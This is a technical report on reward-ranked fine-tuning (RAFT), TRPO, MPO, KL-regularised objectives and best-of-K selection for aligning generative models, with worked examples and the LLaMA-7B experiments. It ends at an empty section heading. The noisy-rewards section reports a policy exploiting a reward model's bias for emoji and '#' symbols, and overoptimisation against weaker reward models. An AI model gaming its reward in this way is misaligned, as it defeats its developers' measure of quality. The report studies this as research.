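# Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) and the policy-improvement methods MPO and TRPO for aligning generative models

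## The objective, the reference model and two ways to limit change

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) are methods for changing a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality. Each also limits how much the model changes. TRPO and MPO come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Both predate today's chatbots, and researchers first used them for control tasks such as moving simulated robots. RAFT dates from 2023 and was designed for language and image models.

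In this report, RAFT means reward-ranked fine-tuning and MPO means maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. RAFT also stands for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, an unrelated technique for training a model to answer from documents in its prompt, and later methods such as *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) share the initials MPO. "Policy improvement" is an older term from reinforcement learning for replacing a policy with one that has a higher expected reward.

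### The model as a policy, and the source of its reward

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible output and generates an answer by sampling from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives each action a probability in each situation. A generative model is therefore a policy π, with the prompt x as the situation and the output y as the action, which has probability π(y | x). A language model's output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

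Most alignment work begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of his online course on post-training that 1,000 to 10,000 good samples can be enough for a single domain, and that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent general starting point. A frozen copy of the resulting model usually serves as the reference model, π_ref, from which developers measure later change.

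A reward r(x, y) provides a scale for comparing answers, which imitating examples does not. It usually comes from one of two sources. The first is a reward model, a network that outputs a single number and is typically a language model with one extra layer. Developers train it on comparisons in which annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The standard assumption, due to Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Under this assumption, annotators choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Lambert notes that adding a constant to every score changes no predicted preference, because only differences matter.

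A verifiable reward comes from a program rather than a reward model. The program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether code passes its tests, and commonly returns 1 or 0. This avoids the main weakness of a reward model, which learns to approximate human judgement and can make errors that training then amplifies.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

A prompt with three possible outputs can illustrate the arithmetic of all these methods. Suppose the reference model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. C has the highest reward but the lowest probability, and the mean reward under the reference model is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

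The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. It is usually called reverse KL when the trained policy comes first, as above, and forward KL when the reference comes first, as in KL(π_ref ‖ π).

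Reverse and forward KL differ most when one policy gives zero probability to an output that the other can produce. Suppose a new policy drops A entirely and gives B and C the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Its reverse KL from the reference is log 2.5, about 0.92 nats, because an output with zero probability under the new policy contributes nothing to the sum. Its forward KL is infinite. If the new policy instead moves some probability onto a fourth output, D, to which the reference gave zero, the reverse KL is infinite, and the forward KL stays finite as long as A, B and C keep some probability. Reverse KL therefore penalises putting probability where the reference has almost none, while forward KL penalises taking probability away from outputs the reference produces. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL from the training data to the model. According to *The Probabilistic Structure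 of Large Language Models* (2026), this is why the fitted model has to keep some probability on every training example.

Textbooks sum this up by calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) limits this rule of thumb to cases where the fitted family is too simple to match its target, such as when a single bell curve is fitted to two peaks. A flexible family can match a two-peaked target well by minimising either divergence.

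Total variation is a blunter measure, half the summed absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\sum_y\left|\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right|$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is the same whichever policy comes first. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of outputs. Dropping A gives a total variation of 0.6. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation never exceeds √(KL/2), whichever direction of KL one uses. A small KL therefore guarantees a small total variation, but total variation can be small even when KL is infinite.

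### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

If training maximises a learned reward and nothing else, the policy may end up exploiting the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty on distance from the reference. For one prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

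where β > 0 sets the price of a nat of change. In training, J is an average over many prompts. The KL term for a language model splits into one log-probability difference per token, so programmers can charge the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

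Each output's reference probability grows or shrinks by a factor that depends exponentially on its reward, and Z rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the exponential tilt of the reference, with β as its temperature. One derivation, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out in full, adds a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to 1 and sets the derivative to zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, needs no calculus. Taking logarithms of the tilt and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

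$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So the tilt is the unique maximiser, the best attainable value is β log Z, and maximising J is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the tilt. Dymetman traces the formula through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

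For the running example with β = 1:

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × e^reward | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |
| Sum or mean | 1 | mean 0.5 | Z = 2.154 | mean reward 1.06 |

The reverse KL from the reference is 0.30 nats, so J = 1.06 − 0.30 ≈ 0.77, which matches log 2.154. The unchanged reference has J = 0.5. Putting all probability on C gives the full reward of 2 but a KL of log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, so J = −0.30. The tilted policy's total variation from the reference is 0.32. Because the rewards span a range of 2, no policy at that distance can gain more than 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 in mean reward, and the tilted policy gains 0.56. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives bounds of this kind from Pinsker's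 inequality, but cautions that most reward models have no upper limit on their scores. For those models, he replaces the fixed range with a condition on how quickly higher scores become less likely under the reference.

Raising β to 2 pulls the solution back towards the reference: mean reward 0.76 at a KL of 0.07. Halving it to 0.5 gives C a probability of 0.66, for a mean reward of 1.59 at 1.06 nats. Between any two outputs the tilt obeys a simple rule, which GX-Chen and colleagues use to work out what the objective asks for:

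$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

C overtakes B only when β falls below 1/log 3, about 0.91. Values common in practice are much smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two outputs that are equally probable under the reference model makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

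When two answers have equal rewards, β does not affect their relative probabilities. If a checker passes both B and C and fails A, the solution keeps B three times as probable as C at every β. With 0/1 verifiable rewards, a rare correct answer therefore stays less probable than a common correct one. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that much of the diversity lost in such training results from the objective itself, so better optimisation will not restore it.

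An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, and a very rare one stays rare unless its reward is large relative to β. If C had started at 0.001, with A and B at 0.65 and 0.349, the tilt at β = 1 would raise it only to about 0.005. Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that distillation, the training of a small model to copy a large one, tends to lose rare behaviours, and that a reference without them then blocks their recovery. In their experiments with the SmolLM2 family of small language models, distilling before aligning gave substantially lower reward than aligning before distilling.

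Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with forward KL, the optimum is proportional to π_ref/(Λ − r), where the constant Λ is greater than the highest reward and is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example with β = 1, the probabilities are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. The two values of β are not on a common scale, so the example can't show which penalty is stronger, but it does show that forward KL, which is supposedly mass-covering, does not guarantee a more even spread.

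### A fixed reference or a moving one

Developers can limit change with a penalty or a hard cap. Mroueh shows that maximising reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ has the same tilted solution as the penalty, with the temperature chosen so that the KL equals Δ. In the running example, a cap of 0.30 nats gives the same policy as a penalty with β = 1. The methods differ more fundamentally in which policy they measure the distance from.

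TRPO measures divergence from the old policy, the version of the model that generated the current batch of samples. The updated policy must stay within the trust region, which is the set of policies within a stated divergence of the old one. The updated model then generates the next batch and becomes the next old policy, so the trust region moves during training, while the reference model in the KL-regularised objective stays fixed. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) uses the reference model to anchor the model to its instruction-tuned starting point, and the old policy to supply the samples and the baseline for the current update.

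Much of the literature does not distinguish between the two limits. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls the penalty towards the reference "the standard trust-region formulation of RL". *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust region using a "fixed reference policy", but then gives the old policy as the typical choice, which is fixed only until the next batch. The confusion is understandable because the algebra is the same once the anchor follows the old policy, and *ADPO* (2025) makes that connection to TRPO explicitly. However, the two limits have very different effects over a whole training run.

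Take the β = 1 tilt as the update rule and apply it repeatedly, each time to the policy that the previous update produced:

| Update | KL from the old policy | KL from the original reference | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.69 | 1.85 |

Each step stays within a limit of 0.30 nats, and the steps get smaller, but after three of them C has a probability of 0.86 and the model is approaching the point where it produces only C. The total drift is also much larger than the sum of the steps, because KL does not add up along a path as ordinary distance does. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) contains the same warning for image models, that updating the reference during training "can accumulate tilt". With the reference fixed, further training at β = 1 would not move the model past the first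 row.

A method can use both limits at once. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) has an objective with two penalties, η times the KL to the old policy and β times the KL to the reference. If each update solves such an objective exactly for a fixed reward, the policy converges to the ordinary tilt of the reference at temperature β, and η affects only how fast it gets there. With η = β = 1, the mean reward in the example rises through 0.76, 0.91 and 0.99 towards 1.06. Slower change is useful because real updates rely on samples from the old policy, and estimates from those samples become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

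Some large-scale training runs have no explicit KL penalty, and so no explicit limit on total drift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites such runs, including one that trained a reasoning model with plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a simpler successor to TRPO) and rule-based rewards. Cha and Cho's 2025 statement that all variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback keep a fixed reference is therefore too strong as a description of current training in general.

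### Five routes to a higher reward

The tilt has a formula, but computing it exactly is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so practical methods work from samples.

- RAFT draws several outputs per prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and runs supervised fine-tuning on the winners, a step which in its ordinary form, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) points out, sets no explicit limit on distance from the reference.
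- MPO tilts the old policy towards higher-scoring samples to make a target distribution, then fits the network to that target.
- TRPO maximises an estimate of the improvement while holding the new policy within a set KL divergence of the old one.
- PPO replaces that constraint with a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to push a sampled token's probability ratio, new policy over old, beyond a set range.
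- DPO, direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses the tilt formula to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, and so trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

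## The RAFT loop of sampling, ranking and fine-tuning

If training maximises expected reward with no penalty for changing the model, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output for each prompt. There are far too many possible outputs to find that one by search. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the best output in a modest sample from the model itself, trains the model on it, and repeats the process with the improved model.

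Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of good answers, though simpler, usually did worse. To match the best policy, a model needs training data that cover the outputs that policy would produce, and no fixed dataset covers a space that large. Fresh samples from the current model at least cover the region the model has reached.

### One round of the loop

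Each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of b prompts and generate K outputs for each.
2. Score every output with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the b winners with the ordinary supervised loss, −log π(y | x).

The updated model generates the samples for the next round, and the loop ends when the reward stops rising.

The batch size b sets how many examples each round of fine-tuning uses. Dong and colleagues use 2,048, so a round with K = 32 generates 65,536 outputs and keeps one in 32. A larger K makes selection stricter but requires more computation. The sampling temperature λ (distinct from β, the temperature of the exponential tilt) controls how varied the K outputs are. If λ is too high, the model starts to produce odd symbols, so Dong and colleagues recommend reading the first set of winning outputs before settling on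 a value. Lambert gives the usual ranges as 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt and temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0.

In the running example, outputs A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With K = 4, RAFT keeps A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. It keeps C whenever C appears at least once, with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, and keeps B with the remaining probability of 0.53. If fine-tuning reproduced these frequencies exactly, the mean reward would rise from 0.5 to 1.21 after one round and to 1.81 after two.

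Selection compounds quickly because the best of four winners, each the best of four samples, is the best of 16 samples from the original model. If fine-tuning reproduced the winners' distribution exactly, T rounds of best-of-K would be equivalent to one round of best-of-K^T. Ten rounds with K = 32 would then amount to picking the best of about 10¹⁵ samples, although real fine-tuning copies its data far less faithfully. Increasing K within a single round helps much less. If rewards have a range of B, the winners' mean reward can exceed the model's by at most √(B² log K / 2), so going from K = 8 to K = 32 raises this ceiling by only 29%. Dong and colleagues give these diminishing returns as a reason to iterate.

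### Why the scale of the reward does not matter

RAFT uses rewards only to select the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, so changing the scores without changing their order within each prompt doesn't affect the training data. If C's reward were 100 instead of 2, best-of-4 selection would still choose it 34% of the time. The exponential tilt, by contrast, depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

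Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt also doesn't change which response RAFT selects, just as it doesn't change the reward model's predicted preferences. PPO is more sensitive to such shifts and is usually more stable when the starting model's reward is close to zero, so Dong and colleagues subtracted 4.82 from every score in their experiments.

Keeping only the top-ranked output for each prompt discards information about the size of the rewards. An output that barely beats the runner-up counts as much as one that wins by a wide margin, and a prompt with K poor outputs still contributes the best of them. An alternative is to keep the highest-scoring outputs in the whole batch. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four outputs each, the top five overall include two for one prompt and none for another, so this rule can favour easy prompts. Dong and colleagues mostly rank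 within prompts because their reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts. They note that when scores are comparable, ranking the whole batch uses samples more efficiently.

RAFT generates, scores and fine-tunes in separate steps, so only one model needs to be in memory at a time. A standard PPO implementation keeps four in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which is a network that estimates future reward. GRPO, a later variant of PPO, has no critic, so RAFT's memory advantage over it is smaller.

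The samples can also come from a different model. When Dong and colleagues ran RAFT on GPT-Neo-2.7B, its mean reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 with its own samples and to 0.74 with samples from a RAFT run on the larger LLaMA-7B. Training on the larger model's samples is distillation, so the 0.74 reflects the quality of LLaMA-7B's answers more than the loop.

### Adding a KL penalty to the ranking

To hold the model near the reference, Dong and colleagues offer an optional version of the loop that ranks outputs by a corrected reward:

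$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

In the first round, the current model is the reference model, so the logarithm is zero for every output and the correction has no effect. From the second round on, the correction lowers the reward of outputs that have become more probable than under the reference model and raises the reward of those that have become less probable.

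After one exact round of best-of-4 in the running example, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −1.53, 0.56 and 1.24. With β = 0.1, the corrected rewards are 0.15, 0.94 and 1.88. Their order is unchanged, so the penalty still doesn't affect which sample is selected. The order first changes when β exceeds about 0.48, where A overtakes B. At β = 1, the corrected rewards are 1.53 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.76 for C. A now ranks first, and the next exact round would raise its probability from 0.13 to 0.43.

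The penalty in the KL-regularised objective acts in proportion to the distance moved, but in a ranking it has no effect until it changes which sample wins, and then it can overshoot. The exponential tilt is the only policy at which all the corrected rewards are equal (to β log Z, or 0.77 in the example at β = 1). With ties broken at random, the loop would stay there, but nothing guarantees that it converges there from another policy. The correction also makes the scale of the reward matter again, because β sets how much reward is deducted per nat. It also requires an extra pass of the samples through both the current model and the reference.

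### The LLaMA-7B experiment

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 112,000 training pairs. Each pair contains two replies in a conversation, and annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful one. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for one epoch on the preferred replies. They then trained a reward model from the smaller Open-LLaMA-3B, and its scores matched the annotators' choices on 75.5% of validation pairs.

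RAFT and PPO both started from the fine-tuned model and used 82,147 prompts of at most 256 tokens, with replies of up to 128 tokens. Each RAFT round trained for two epochs on the highest-ranked replies. For PPO, the researchers tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates. They measured the mean reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and, to check fluency, the perplexity on 6,000 held-out preferred replies. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

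| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity | Word variety (MSTTR) | Distinct word pairs | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 0.579 | 0.258 | 119.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.772 | 3.781 | 0.597 | 0.250 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 127.8 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 0.598 | 0.265 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, K = 8, λ = 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 0.605 | 0.263 | 146.1 |
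| RAFT, K = 32, λ = 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 0.611 | 0.258 | 156.2 |

MSTTR is the average share of distinct words in 100-word segments, and the next column gives distinct word pairs as a share of all word pairs. RAFT scores highest on the first measure and PPO on the second, but the differences are small. The second measure tends to fall as texts get longer.

The reward model gave the dataset's human-preferred replies a score of 1.873, lower than the scores for replies from either method. RAFT's clearest advantage is in perplexity, which rises with reward under both methods but rises more under PPO. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT balanced reward and perplexity better only once the reward passed 1.85. They say PPO may be preferable for slight modifications, because RAFT's first rounds of fine-tuning change the model considerably.

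They also compared replies to 100 randomly chosen prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and seven human experts judged the pairs without knowing which model wrote which reply.

| RAFT with K = 32 against | GPT-4: wins, losses, ties | Humans: wins, losses, ties |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 65, 32, 3 | 66, 14, 20 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 69, 28, 3 | 44, 32, 24 |
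| RAFT with K = 8 | 48, 37, 15 | 40, 24, 36 |

The mean reward rose with the sample size K. With λ = 0.85, it was 2.180 at K = 8, 2.251 at K = 16 and 2.329 at K = 32, the highest in the paper. Perplexity was 3.953 in all three cases.

Temperature had less effect on reward and more on variety. At K = 8, raising the temperature λ from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the reward from 2.198 to 2.143 and raised MSTTR from 0.581 to 0.605. The fine-tuned starting model had an MSTTR of 0.597, so RAFT increased word variety at λ = 1.0 and reduced it at 0.7 and 0.85.

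The temperature runs also show that fine-tuning copies the winners incompletely. With K = 32 and λ = 1.0, the first round's winners had a mean reward of 3.43, while the final model reached 2.294 on the test prompts. The test used a lower sampling temperature, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gains clearly did not compound over the rounds as the exact calculation would suggest.

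Dong and colleagues tested the KL-corrected ranking with K = 8 and λ = 1.0. The mean reward fell from 2.143 with no penalty to 2.087, 2.038 and 2.029 at coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. Larger coefficients kept the model closer to its starting point, but perplexity stayed between 3.92 and 3.95 and the diversity measures barely changed. The correction would be useful to a developer who has to limit KL divergence, but it did not make the text more fluent in these runs.

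### How far the comparison with PPO holds

RAFT updated all of LLaMA-7B's weights, while PPO updated only low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices trained while the original weights stay frozen. PPO used adapters because full training ran out of memory on the eight 48-gigabyte GPUs available. Without a RAFT run on adapters or a PPO run on all the weights, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the algorithm. The result is fair evidence only of what each method could do on that hardware in 2023.

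The main comparison also uses the PPO model with the heavier KL penalty. Against the PPO model with the lighter penalty, RAFT's reward lead at K = 32 shrinks from 0.22 to 0.13. Under the reward model's Bradley–Terry assumption, a lead of that size corresponds to a preference of about 53% to 47%. At K = 8 and λ = 1.0, RAFT's reward of 2.143 is no higher than the lighter-penalty model's 2.16, and lower temperatures raise it only to 2.18 and 2.20. RAFT's lead in reward therefore comes mostly from the larger K, while its lead in perplexity, 3.92 against 4.47, is already present at K = 8.

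Another problem is that the reward model used in training also scored the results, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would score well. The GPT-4 and human judgments are therefore a useful check, and both clearly favour RAFT over the PPO model with the heavier penalty. The human evidence is weak for the PPO model with the lighter penalty. RAFT won 44 of those comparisons, lost 32 and tied 24, and fair coin flips would split the 76 decided comparisons at least that unevenly about one time in five. GPT-4 preferred RAFT by a wide margin in the same comparison, but RAFT's replies were also 25% longer, and language models used as judges often favour longer replies, though the prompt told GPT-4 to disregard length.

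Dong and colleagues report that RAFT training took an average of 5 hours for K = 8, 6.05 hours for K = 16 and 7.05 hours for K = 32, over three runs each. Quadrupling K made training only 41% longer because the larger samples needed 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18. The fastest PPO configuration, which used a KL coefficient of 0.01, took about 8.7 hours. The paper's tables list no reward for that setting, so readers can't tell what quality it reached in that time.

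### Noisy and exploitable rewards

Selecting from several samples should make RAFT less sensitive to random errors in the reward, and Dong and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the scores. In one test, every score received noise. In two others, only about a fifth of the scores received it, chosen either by prompt or by reply, and the noise also shifted those scores up or down on average. PPO learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 stayed close to its noise-free curve. Noise sometimes caused the second-best reply to be selected, but the selected replies were still much better than the model's average reply, and a shift applied to every reply to a prompt did not change their ranking. PPO ran without the subtraction that normally stabilises it, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

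In an early version of the experiment, the reward model made a systematic error: it favoured emoji and the # symbol, and the language model soon put them at random places in its replies. The researchers noticed because the variety of the winning replies dropped sharply, and they removed or cleaned the affected examples before fine-tuning. RAFT makes such errors easy to fix once they are recognised, because each round produces a finished dataset that a person or program can inspect before the model learns from it.

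Dong and colleagues also deliberately provoked overoptimisation. They trained two weaker reward models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), and used the 3-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. In both RAFT and PPO runs, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the weaker model's score kept rising or levelled off. With the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO and then fell considerably. The decline was much smaller with the GPT-Neo model. The decline typically began when the weaker model's score started rising more slowly or levelled off, so they recommend stopping early, though RAFT's usual rule is to continue until the reward converges.

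### The same loop before and after RAFT

The idea of generating better-than-average behaviour and training on it is older than RAFT. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in 2017 for the board game Hex. A slow tree search finds stronger moves than the neural network would choose alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network guides the next search. In RAFT, best-of-K sampling replaces the tree search.

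In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model attempts a question, and its reasoning is added to the training set if the final answer is correct. When the model fails, STaR adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and has the model generate reasoning that leads to that answer. This provides some training data from questions that are too hard for plain sampling.

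Meta's Llama 2 team used rejection sampling, their name for the best-of-K loop, at a larger scale in 2023. They sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller chat models on its best responses. In the final stage, they ran PPO on the result. Lambert notes that OpenAI's WebGPT and Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants also used rejection sampling. He finds it puzzling that no one has published a fully open reproduction, and suspects that training the reward model involves subtle tricks.

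ReST, introduced by Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, reduces the computation needed for generation by producing one large batch of samples and fine-tuning on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time. Later that year, Singh and colleagues adapted it into ReST-EM, which uses 0/1 rewards for mathematics and code. ReST-EM restarts each round of fine-tuning from the base model to limit drift, whereas RAFT continues from the latest version.

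The "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a general method for fitting models with hidden variables. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BRiTE*, use it as a common account of this whole family. Suppose a checker accepts some outputs, and the aim is to raise the log-probability that the model produces an accepted one. For any distribution q over the accepted outputs,

$$\log\sum_{y\ \mathrm{accepted}}\pi(y\mid x)\ \ge\ \sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y\mid x)-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$$

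The two sides are equal when q is the model's distribution restricted to accepted outputs. The expectation step draws samples from this q by sampling from the model and discarding rejected outputs. The maximisation step fine-tunes the model on the remaining samples, which raises the first term on the right. If both steps are exact, the probability of an accepted output cannot fall.

In the running example, if a checker accepts B and C, one exact round gives B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25, and further rounds don't change these probabilities. RAFT with graded rewards would keep moving towards C. The guarantee therefore fits STaR and ReST-EM better than RAFT's original use with a learned reward model.

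Discarding failures works only when the model succeeds often enough to leave something to train on. Zhong and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train a model to produce good reasoning, and they report better results than rejection sampling on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

### Rejection sampling in current training pipelines

Recent pipelines often use rejection sampling alongside reinforcement learning. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed application studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that a growing number combine supervised and reinforcement stages. For reasoning tasks, they describe fine-tuning a model on its own filtered samples as one way to use an easily obtained signal, such as a correct final answer, when checking each step would take too much work.

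*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the technical report on a vision-language model for robots and other physical-world agents, describes one such pipeline in detail. The developers start with supervised fine-tuning, including a few tens of thousands of worked reasoning examples, and continue with GRPO on tasks that mostly have automatically checkable answers. The resulting model then generates four reasoning attempts per question, and the developers keep only those that pass the answer check used in the GRPO stage. Another language model rejects reasoning that is incoherent or repetitive or that ignores the image, and the developers favour questions on which the surviving attempts agree. About a million examples remain after this filtering.

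The developers train a fresh model on these examples and the remaining direct-answer data, starting from the pre-trained checkpoint rather than the generator because reinforcement learning had narrowed the generator's range of outputs. They judged one pass of this cycle to be enough. In a second round of reinforcement learning, they train one specialist model on graded rewards and another on pass-or-fail rewards, then merge the two models' weights.

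Unlike in RAFT, the reward increase here comes mainly from reinforcement learning, and rejection sampling is used to transfer the learned reasoning to a model that has not yet drifted. The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for the strongest model of comparable size, but those scores reflect the whole pipeline, including its new training data, so they can't be credited to this stage.

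*SlimSearcher* (2026), a method for training web-search agents, uses rejection sampling at an earlier stage, to build the data for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers run each query four times and keep only queries with at least one success and one failure. From the successful attempts, they keep the one with the lowest combined use of tool calls and tokens. This design keeps RAFT's ranking step but applies it only to correct attempts, which it ranks by efficiency.

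These reports show that the technique is in use in 2026, but they are too few to show how common it is, and there are other ways to consolidate what models learn through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training specialist models by fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and replacing the previous pipeline's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own outputs and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token, so even a failed attempt provides a training signal.

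## How far best-of-K selection moves a model

RAFT's ordinary loop has no KL penalty or cap on change, but its selection step is inherently limited. An output can be selected only if it appears among the K samples, which happens with at most K times its probability under the model that generated them. One round of selection therefore can't make any output more than K times as probable. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio, so it can't exceed log K, and a closer calculation lowers this bound by up to one nat.

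### The winner's distribution and the KL bound

Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Suppose that no two outputs have the same reward. The winner scores no higher than y exactly when all K samples do, which has probability F(y)^K. Subtracting the probability that all K score lower leaves the probability that y itself wins:

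$$\pi_K(y)=F(y)^K-F^-(y)^K$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this for any model with finitely many outputs. In the running example, F is 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C, so K = 4 gives them probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, as before. The KL divergence of that policy from the reference is 0.52 nats.

To get a bound for every model, start with an idealised one that has so many outputs that none has noticeable probability. Each sample's rank u = F(y) is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of K ranks has density Ku^(K−1). The KL between the two distributions of ranks is

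$$\int_0^1 K u^{K-1}\log\!\left(K u^{K-1}\right)du=\log K+(K-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}$$

because log u averages −1/K for the highest rank.

A real model is a coarser version of the idealised one. Give each output a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability, in order of reward. Drawing u uniformly and looking up its output reproduces the model, and looking up the highest of K draws reproduces best-of-K. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that passing two distributions through the same function never increases the KL between them. Hence

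$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_K\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}$$

Mroueh gives this proof using exponential rather than uniform variables. For K = 4, the bound is 0.64 nats, compared with 0.52 nats in the example. The bound rises to 1.20 nats for K = 8 and 2.50 nats for K = 32.

### When the bound is not an equality

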